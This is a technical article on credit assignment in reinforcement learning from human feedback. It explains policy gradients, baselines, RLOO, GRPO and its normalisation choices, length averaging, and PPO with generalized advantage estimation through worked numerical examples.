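# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning from human feedback

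## How a score on a response becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely and low-scoring text less likely. Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers now use it as one of several stages in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

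Credit assignment determines what a score changes. The score is one number, but the response may be hundreds of words long, with most of them fine and a few bad. A rule must connect the number to particular responses and to particular words in them, and the choice of rule affects what the model produces afterwards.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until a special end token comes up. The probability of a complete response is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026):

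π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response y, and π is the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

A 200-token response has a probability of less than one in a billion even if each of its tokens has a probability of 90 percent. Training methods cannot list every possible response and weigh each one, so they use sampled responses, which are complete outputs that the software draws at random from the policy during training.

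### Turning comparisons into a score

People can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, is the standard example of turning such preferences into a score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers. They trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

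With these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a six-billion-parameter language model altered to output a single number in place of the next token. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two responses to the same prompt, they imply a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

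The contractors ranked whole responses without marking which sentences made an answer better or worse, so the information needed for credit assignment is already missing from the data.

The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy responded to each prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used the score to update the policy. The results made the method famous. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

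A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and hard optimisation against it tends to turn up text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ). This is a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, in their case the policy as it stood before this stage. The full reward for a response becomes

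R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the size of the charge. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the charge for that token is β × log 2, or about 0.69β. A token that has become less likely than it was brings a refund. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial, because without it the text loses coherence. Practice has since moved: Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch it off.

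### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward J, the average over all the responses the policy could produce, with each response weighted by its probability:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), summed over every response y

To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which J rises fastest. Treat R for the moment as a fixed number for each response. Then only π depends on the parameters, and

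∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible response. A standard identity gets around the problem. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇ log π, and substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

Each term now carries the factor π(y | x), so the sum is again an average over responses from the policy and can be estimated from samples. The algorithm draws some responses, computes R × ∇ log π for each, and takes the mean. This is the policy gradient, and Williams named its simplest form REINFORCE in 1992.

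The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward R sets how far to move along it, or against it if R is negative. Because the reward enters the formula only as a number, it can come from any source, but the formula has no term for why the response received that score.

Now take the logarithm of the product from earlier. It becomes a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

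Multiplying the gradient of this sum by R multiplies every term by R. A single score on a 200-token response therefore produces 200 adjustments, one per token, all scaled by R. The multiplier is the same for every token because the only available reward is one number for the whole response, not because anyone judged the tokens equally deserving.

### Subtracting a baseline

If every response scores between 10 and 11, the formula strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the worst. The policy still improves on average, because probabilities must sum to one and the formula pushes responses that score 11 slightly harder than those that score 10. But the useful signal is only this small difference between large numbers.

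The remedy is a baseline, the score expected before anyone has seen the sample. The algorithm subtracts it from the actual score and uses R − b as the multiplier. This leaves the expected update unchanged, for a simple reason. The subtracted part contributes, on average,

b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument needs b to be independent of the sampled response, though b may differ from prompt to prompt. (The same identity justifies treating R as fixed in the derivation, even though the KL penalty inside it depends on the parameters: the extra term it produces also averages to zero.)

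A small example shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose a policy has two equally likely responses, scoring 11 and 10, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the better one. The gradient of log π is then +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an update of either +5.5 or −5. These average to 0.25, the correct value, but it would take more than 400 samples to bring the typical error down to that size. With a baseline of 10.5, the better response gives 0.5 × 0.5 and the worse gives −0.5 × −0.5. Both equal 0.25, so one sample is enough. In real cases a baseline never removes all the noise, and the average score isn't always the baseline that removes the most, but subtracting it does remove the arbitrary offset in the scores.

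Ahmadian and colleagues describe a baseline that takes almost no computation, a running average of all the rewards so far. Other methods sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare them with one another. Subtracting the baseline from an output's reward gives the advantage, which is how much better or worse the output did than the baseline.

### A helpful answer with one false sentence

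For example, a user might ask for help planning a visit to the Eiffel Tower and get a useful 200-token answer that covers tickets, queues and the best time of day. One 20-token sentence in it gives the year the tower opened as 1899 instead of 1889. If the policy gets the year right in 80 percent of its answers to this prompt, and the answers are otherwise equally good, then an answer scores 1 with the right year and 0 with the wrong one. The baseline is then 0.8, and the answer with the wrong year has an advantage of −0.8.

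Credit assignment has to determine how much more or less likely to make each sampled response, and how to divide credit among the tokens within it. The baseline mostly determines the first, giving −0.8 to an answer with the wrong year and +0.2 to an answer with the right one. The plain policy gradient doesn't distinguish among tokens, so all 200 tokens in the wrong-year answer get the same −0.8, although 180 of them are good advice.

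Ideal credit assignment would leave the 180 tokens alone and put the whole penalty on the false sentence. Within that sentence, it would penalize only the tokens that spell the year, since "The tower opened to the public in" contains no error. The definition of advantage gives this result when applied to single tokens. A token's advantage is the expected final score just after it minus the expected final score just before it. The expected score is 0.8 before the year and 0 after "1899", so the year gets −0.8. Every other token gets 0 because it doesn't change the expected score. Nobody knows these expectations during training, so methods that use them have to estimate them, for instance with a value function.

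Even in the ideal case, the credit a piece of text gets depends on what it is compared with. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines this credit by returning to the state just before the text, substituting an alternative, letting the model continue under the same procedure, and comparing the average scores. Writing "1899" lowers the average score by a full point compared with writing the correct year, by 0.8 compared with the policy's usual behaviour, which is right four times in five, and not at all compared with writing another wrong year. Zhang also warns against treating a prediction of the score as a measure of what caused it. A model that reads the text and predicts a lower score has detected something correlated with failure, which may not be the fault itself.

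These problems get worse as responses get longer. Zhang puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. A solution to a hard competition math problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and the record of an agent using tools over many turns often reaches 100,000 to 500,000. The method that spreads one number evenly over a 200-token response does the same with these longer ones.

### One action or two hundred

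Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a series of actions taken in states, but researchers disagree about what counts as an action when a language model answers a question.

In one description, the whole response is a single action. The policy receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, and Ouyang and colleagues described the training of InstructGPT this way. In the other description, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human feedback with feedback from AI models, uses this description, with a reward of zero at every token until the last, which receives the score for the complete response.

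The bandit and token-level descriptions can produce the same update. If all the reward arrives at the end and the method does not discount later rewards, the total reward still to come at every token is the final score, so each token gets the same multiplier as in the bandit version. The updates differ only when something varies from token to token. The baseline can vary if the method keeps a separate one for each partial response. The KL penalty can vary if the token version applies it at each token. InstructGPT did this, so part of its reward was specific to each token even though the part from human feedback was not. The reward itself can also vary if someone finds a way to split it across tokens.

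Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the token version is unnecessary for RLHF. Only complete responses receive a score, and the "environment" just appends the chosen token, so there is no need to model intermediate states. They tested this by training with REINFORCE, using one running-average baseline, and with an otherwise similar method that learned a baseline for every partial response. GPT-4, in place of human judges, compared the outputs with reference answers.

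| Task and base model | Whole response as one action (win rate, %) | Each token as an action (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 37.9 | 36.4 |
| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 55.3 | 52.3 |

PPO, which also works token by token, did worse than either, at 67.6, 29.2 and 32.0. These results are good reasons to doubt that a learned per-token baseline was worth using in 2024, but they are weaker evidence about credit for individual tokens in general. Responses in the Llama dialogue runs averaged 47 tokens with REINFORCE and 39 with the per-token baseline, and spreading credit evenly across tokens does the least harm in short texts. The experiment also gave the token version no token-level rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues list as a limitation.

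*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) makes the opposite case with a counting argument. All possible responses form a tree in which each of A tokens in the vocabulary opens a new branch at each of H steps, giving Aᴴ complete paths. In the worst case, a learner that sees only a score at the end of each path has to distinguish all of them, while one that also sees a reward at every branch can rule out whole sections of the tree at once. If the best policy gives some response a probability of at least 1/A^ξ, with ξ no larger than H, the second learner needs only on the order of A^(ξ+1) tries. With ten tokens, six steps and ξ = 2, that is on the order of a thousand tries, compared with a million for the first learner.

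The counting argument is correct, but it depends on accurate token-level rewards, which a ranking of whole responses doesn't supply. It also applies to a search that starts from nothing, whereas RLHF starts from a trained model that already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, a point Ahmadian and colleagues rely on heavily. So the main disagreement is over whether anyone can produce token-level signals accurate enough to be useful, which matters much more than whether a response is treated as one action or two hundred.

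### A wrong score and a misplaced one

Two different things can go wrong when the Eiffel Tower answer meets its penalty, and they need different repairs.

The score itself may be wrong. A reward model might score the answer with the false year highly because its tone is confident, or penalise a correct answer because it is blunt. This is a reward error, and some of it is unavoidable. In the InstructGPT work, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of contractors held out from training 69.6 percent of the time. Even perfect credit assignment would not fix a reward error, because it distributes the score among the words without correcting it.

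The score may also be right but affect text that didn't earn it. The answer deserved to lose a point for its false year, but the advice about tickets lost probability too. This is a credit error, and even a perfect judge of whole responses would not fix it.

With enough samples, much of the credit error cancels. In the Eiffel Tower answer, the sentences before the year appear with both right and wrong years, so they get +0.2 four times in five and −0.8 once in five, which averages to zero. The credit for the year itself does not cancel, because "1889" always gets +0.2 and "1899" always gets −0.8. Text after the wrong year also gets −0.8 every time. This has no effect on average, because any other continuation would have received the same penalty, but each individual update still makes the sampled text less likely. Real training runs have a limited number of samples, and how quickly the noise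 clears depends on how closely penalties follow the faulty text, which is called contingency.

The two errors can look the same in the policy's behaviour. Suppose the policy stops mentioning ticket queues after training. The reward model may have given answers low scores because they discussed queues, in which case better comparisons or a better reward model would fix the problem. Or queues may have often appeared in answers that scored low because they contained a false year. In that case, the developers could double their spending on human judgement and see no improvement.

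## One score for the whole response

The simplest way to turn a response's score into credit is to give every token in the response the same amount. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all do this and differ only in how they compute the amount.

### REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE with a baseline b moves the policy's parameters along

(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

The running-average baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues describe is the same for every prompt, so it can be far from the reward the policy usually gets on a particular one. If rewards have averaged 0.6 and the policy usually scores 0.1 on some hard question, an unusually good answer that scores 0.3 still gets an advantage of −0.3. The update is right on average, but it takes many samples to average out the noise.

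RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) takes its baseline from the same prompt. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed it in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF. The policy writes k responses, and each one's baseline is the mean reward of the other k − 1:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the sample, so subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the gradient. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the result is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The method also doesn't need to keep a learned value function in memory.

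Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other seven. Seven responses score 0 and one, which contains a false statement, scores −c. The penalised response gets an advantage of −c, because the others average 0. Each of the other seven gets an advantage of +c/7, because the responses it is compared with average −c/7. The eight advantages add up to zero, and the seven ordinary responses gain credit only because the eighth scored badly.

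A comparison like this can even reward a mistake. If c is 10 and one of the seven unpenalised responses now loses a point for a smaller mistake, it scores −1 while the other responses in the group average about −1.43. Its advantage is therefore +0.43, and the update makes it more likely. Over many groups this evens out, because the other responses will usually score higher than they do here.

### GRPO and the size of a penalty

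*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a cheaper alternative to PPO, with the group's scores in place of a learned value function. If μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its population standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), every token in response i gets

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The mean μ includes the response's own reward, but this turns out not to matter. For a group of G responses, a line of algebra gives

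Rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1) / G) × (Rᵢ − mean of the others)

Subtracting the group mean therefore gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant, 7/8 in a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. The real difference is the division by σ. In the example μ is −c/8 and σ is √7 × c/8, or about 0.33c, so

penalised response: (−7c/8) / (√7 × c/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

each of the others: (c/8) / (√7 × c/8) = 1/√7 ≈ +0.38

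The size of the penalty has cancelled out.

| Penalty c | RLOO, penalised response | RLOO, each other response | GRPO, penalised response | GRPO, each other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.014 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 1 | −1 | +0.14 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 10 | −10 | +1.43 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Reward-model scores have no natural unit, and they may spread over ten points on one prompt and a tenth of a point on another. After the division, both prompts produce updates of a similar size, and developers can keep the same learning rate when they change the reward model.

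Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the effect of a penalty's severity. If a penalty for dangerous advice is the only difference within a group, raising it from 1 to 10 leaves the update unchanged. Severity matters only if the group contains other differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

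*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a case where this caused trouble. The reward for a correct answer was 1 minus a length penalty of at most α. If all the answers to a prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest gets an advantage of (α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, however small α is. A penalty intended to be mild therefore has a strong effect. In an experiment that included the division by the standard deviation, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy fell.

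### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Dividing by σ also changes how much each prompt counts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that σ is small for questions the policy almost always or almost never gets right, so the division gives those questions more weight, which they call a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses Rᵢ − μ without the division, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to the constant factor.

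How large is the bias? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked it out exactly for answers that score either 1 or 0. If k of G answers are correct, the GRPO update for the prompt is

σ × (average gradient of the correct answers − average gradient of the wrong ones), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Without the division, the multiplier is σ². A group of eight that splits evenly has σ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, while a group with one failure has σ = 0.33 and σ² = 0.11. The group with one failure therefore counts 66 percent as much as the even split under GRPO and 44 percent as much under Dr. GRPO. The division narrows the gap, but the even split still counts more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rare response in such a group.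 The lone failure gets −2.65, compared with −1 for a failure in an even split, and the seven successes get smaller advantages than successes in an even split.

Bay and Yearick then applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. In very large groups, problems with solve rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent receive 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

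A developer may want this extra weight on hard problems. In the same simulation, which modeled each of 6,000 prompts as a single adjustable probability, the solve rate on the hardest quarter reached 99 percent with division by σ and 88 percent without it. Part of that difference may come from larger updates. With scores of 0 and 1, σ never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the learning rate also changes.

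Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by σ as a way to set the step size automatically. An algorithm can safely take longer steps where the expected reward curves less sharply. In their model, the curvature for a question is small when the variance of its rewards is small, so dividing by σ gives such questions longer steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with and without the division. After 300 iterations, the version with it led by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the gap then narrowed but did not close. With a 7-billion-parameter model and problems it could mostly solve already, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

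Maths answers have exact scores, but RLHF relies on a reward model whose scores contain noise. The scores of eight equally good answers might differ by a few hundredths of a point, and the division turns those differences into advantages of around one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in the divided update, which rises as the variance of the rewards falls. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds that the formula treats every score in a group as equally reliable.

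*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this directly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a pairwise reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Removing the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. GPT-4o judged both. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with exact scores.

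Removing the division can also cause serious problems. *GDPO* (2026) reports on small Qwen models that learned to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With the division, 76 percent of outputs had the correct format. Without it, none did, although average accuracy fell only from 30 to 29 percent. Normalising each reward separately before adding them worked best, with 81 percent correct format and 33 percent accuracy.

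One compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that all prompts share one scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared the options on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found this the most robust. They also found that not dividing by the standard deviation at all helped on easy training data, where most groups have nearly uniform scores. Ge and colleagues, working at 1.5 billion parameters, got better results with each group's own standard deviation than with a batch-wide one, so the question remains open for maths. For RLHF with a single noisy reward model, the Llama experiment is the most relevant evidence, and it favours not dividing by the group's own standard deviation.

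The choice can affect the final policy as well as the speed of training. With right-or-wrong scores, both versions would eventually solve every prompt. But when the reward includes a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that the division shifts the policy's final balance between two answers by as much as 0.19.

### Inside the penalised response

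If the penalised response is the Eiffel Tower answer with the wrong year, GRPO assigns the same advantage, −2.65, to "1899" and to every token of the true advice on tickets and queues.

The same push moves some tokens more than others. If the policy gave a token a probability of 99 percent, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own raw score is only 0.01, compared with 0.8 for a token at 20 percent. Words that grammar or context almost forces therefore hardly move. The damage is mainly to true text where the policy had real alternatives, such as where it chose to mention evening queues at all.

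Some of the misplaced credit cancels within the group. If all eight answers open with the same sentence, that sentence receives −c once and +c/7 seven times under RLOO, which add up to zero. A tip about evening queues that appears only in the penalised answer gets −c with nothing to offset it. Its gains and losses average out only over later groups, and only if it appears equally often with right and wrong years.

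Misassigned credit doesn't average out if the true text and the error tend to occur together. Suppose half the answers include a paragraph of history, only those answers mention the opening year, and 40 percent of them get it wrong. An answer scores 1 unless it contains the wrong year, in which case it scores 0, so the average score is 0.8. Answers with the history paragraph average 0.6, which gives them a mean advantage of −0.2, and answers without it get +0.2. More samples only make this difference clearer. The policy learns to leave out history, which raises its average reward because the mistakes occur there. It also learns to prefer the correct year, 1889, over 1899, but the update doesn't ensure that this happens before the history paragraph disappears.

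Cancellation also requires many samples. A useful sentence that the policy writes once in ten thousand answers may appear only once in training, in an answer that receives a penalty. Each update also changes the policy that generates the next samples. Once the tip about queues becomes less likely, it appears in fewer answers, so training has fewer chances to make it likely again.

Learning is slower with longer responses. The update for a response is a sum over its tokens, but only a few tokens affect the score, and the rest add noise that averages to zero. If each token contributes a similar amount, the typical size of the total noise grows with the square root of the length, while the signal from the wrong year stays the same. A response of 20,000 tokens therefore has about ten times the noise of one with 200, and training needs about 100 times as many samples to reach the same ratio of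 signal to noise. Zhang cites software-engineering agents that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In a run like that, a wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

### Averaging over length

GRPO as first published makes another choice that affects credit. It averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, so the weight of each token is

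Aᵢ / (G × length of response i)

The algorithm in effect optimises the advantage divided by length. With an advantage of −1, each token in a 200-token wrong answer gets −0.005 before the division by G, and each token in a 2,000-token one gets −0.0005. Training lowers the probability of the short wrong answer more, so among wrong answers probability shifts towards long ones. Among correct answers it shifts towards short ones, which get more credit per token.

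Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate example answers. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that part of the growth might come from the averaging. They found the same division by length in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, though the published PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

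Wrong answers from R1-Zero averaged about 8,200 characters and correct ones about 5,000, but this difference does not prove the bias by itself, because hard questions call for longer answers and also produce more mistakes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives better evidence. In its experiment, a form of supervised training on both correct and incorrect responses, with credit spread in the same way, led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

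Dr. GRPO fixes the problem by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of by each response's length. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table compares the rules for a group of two responses with equal advantages and a maximum length of 3,000 tokens.

| Method | Weight per token, 200-token response | Weight per token, 2,000-token response | Long response's share of the total |
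|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 50% |
| DAPO | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 91% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 91% |

Dr. GRPO and DAPO both give every token in a group the same weight. In Dr. GRPO that weight is also the same across groups, whereas DAPO's divisor grows with the length of the sampled responses, so a token counts for less in a group of long responses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths problems. Responses grew longer at first under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy. The experiment can't separate the effects of the length rule and the standard deviation because it changed both together, but the length rule is more likely to have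 caused the difference in length.

The DAPO team was more worried about long responses that degenerate into repetition and gibberish, which per-response averaging barely penalises. The team added its changes one by one to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each version on AIME 2024, a US competition for strong high-school students. Together, the changes raised the score from 30 to 50 percent. Counting tokens equally added only one point, from 41 to 42, though the team reports that it also made training more stable and controlled the growth in length better. DAPO still divides by the group's standard deviation.

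Later results on token-level averaging are mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it helped base models but did little for models that had already been through alignment training. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) reports that it led to fewer loss spikes and slightly better results for models that generate text by denoising. But long responses dominate the total under this rule, and they are also the noisiest. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents, became unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures. Its developers consider token-level averaging sound in theory, but they prefer to average over the tokens of each complete run and then over runs. This is more stable, but it again gives long failures a lighter penalty per token. According to *ARLArena* (2026), averaging per response and averaging over all tokens are still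 the two most common rules.

### The case for uniform credit

Uniform credit is crude, but its errors are mostly noise, which shrinks with more samples. A method that estimates each token's contribution can be wrong in the same direction every time, and more samples won't correct that. Uniform credit also saves memory. PPO can require four large models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. REINFORCE and RLOO don't need the value function.

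Ahmadian and colleagues made this case in 2024 with the experiments on summarisation and dialogue in which plain REINFORCE beat PPO and RLOO did better still. With four responses per prompt, RLOO's win rate was 77.9 percent on summarisation (10.3 percentage points above PPO), 43.7 percent on dialogue with Pythia (14.5 points above) and 64.1 percent on dialogue with Llama (32.1 points above). In a separate test, they varied how much PPO relied on predictions from partly written responses, and the reward fell as that reliance increased. They argue that noise is a smaller problem with a pretrained policy than in traditional reinforcement learning, and that reducing it isn't worth the systematic error these predictions introduce.

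The size of the lead over PPO deserves some caution. On the Llama dialogue task, responses averaged 17 tokens after PPO and 61 after RLOO. Such short answers suggest that something went wrong in the PPO runs. If so, the runs show how hard PPO is to tune more than how well it can perform. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's judgments against human judgments.

Uniform credit has since worked on much longer responses. DAPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and it scored 50 percent on AIME with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. DeepSeek's method had scored 47 percent with the same base model and twice as many training steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues used only a group mean, a batch-wide standard deviation and token-level averaging, and outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on average across six maths benchmarks.

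These successes came under conditions that RLHF often lacks. A program checked each final answer, so the scores contained little noise, and the systems drew enough samples for much of the misplaced credit to cancel out. DAPO used 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 responses per batch. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than is usual in RLHF, because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison within the group. The maths comparisons also tested one form of uniform credit against another, so they don't show how much an accurate estimate for each token would add.

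## Estimating what each token contributed

To give different tokens different credit, a training method must estimate the expected final score at each point in the response. Developers can train a second network to make these estimates, which takes little computing per token but can introduce systematic errors. They can also have the policy finish a partial response several times and average the scores. This gives estimates that are right on average but takes far more computing.

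### The value function in PPO

A value function V(s) gives the expected reward if the policy completes a response from s, the prompt plus the text so far. PPO trains a model to approximate this function. The model starts as a copy of a language model, usually the reward model or the initial policy, with a new output layer that produces one number at every token. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the rewards the completed responses received.

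PPO also limits how far a batch of samples can move any one token. Sampling is expensive, so the algorithm makes several updates from each batch, and without a limit these can go much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a clipped objective. For a token with advantage A, it is

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. In the Eiffel Tower answer, if "1899" had a probability of 20 percent when sampled and has a negative advantage, the objective stops pushing that probability down once it reaches 16 percent. Updates for other tokens may still change it. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.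 GRPO uses the same clipping.

### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually computes advantages with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who developed it to teach simulated robots to walk. It starts from the one-step error, the amount by which a single token changes the expected reward:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

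The reward rₜ is zero until the last token, leaving aside any KL penalty, and the value after the last token is zero because nothing more can happen. The advantage estimate adds up the errors from token t onwards, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In language-model training, γ is normally 1 because the only reward comes at the end. The parameter λ controls how much the estimate relies on the value function. With λ = 0, a token's credit is its own one-step error, so the estimate relies most on the value function. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the credit is the sum of the errors from that token onward, which equals the final reward minus V(sₜ). This estimate is correct on average even if V is badly wrong, but it is noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues point out that a γ below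 1 biases the update even when the value function is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 does so only when the value function is inaccurate.

Suppose an answer contains the four tokens "in 1899 to visitors" and gets a final reward of 0. The value network's predictions before these tokens are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Token | Value before it | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.95 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
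| in | 0.8 | 0 | −0.74 | −0.8 |
| 1899 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.78 | −0.8 |
| to | 0.2 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.2 |
| visitors | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0, most of the penalty falls on the wrong year, "1899". The harmless last word gets −0.2 because the network's prediction fell only to 0.2 after "1899" and didn't reach 0 until the answer ended. A perfect value function would have fallen to 0 right after "1899", and the credits would have been 0, −0.8, 0 and 0.

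With λ = 1, "in" gets as much blame as "1899", and only further samples cancel out the blame on "in". The common setting of λ = 0.95 gives almost the same credits in an example this short, but differs over longer distances. When γλ = 0.95, a final reward of 1 adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, to the credit of a token 20 places back, and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, to one 100 places back. For tokens further back, the final reward affects credit almost entirely through the value network, which must have learned to predict it.

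### PPO on long responses

The usual PPO settings fail on long solutions to hard maths problems. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems. Its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced both problems to two faults in the value network.

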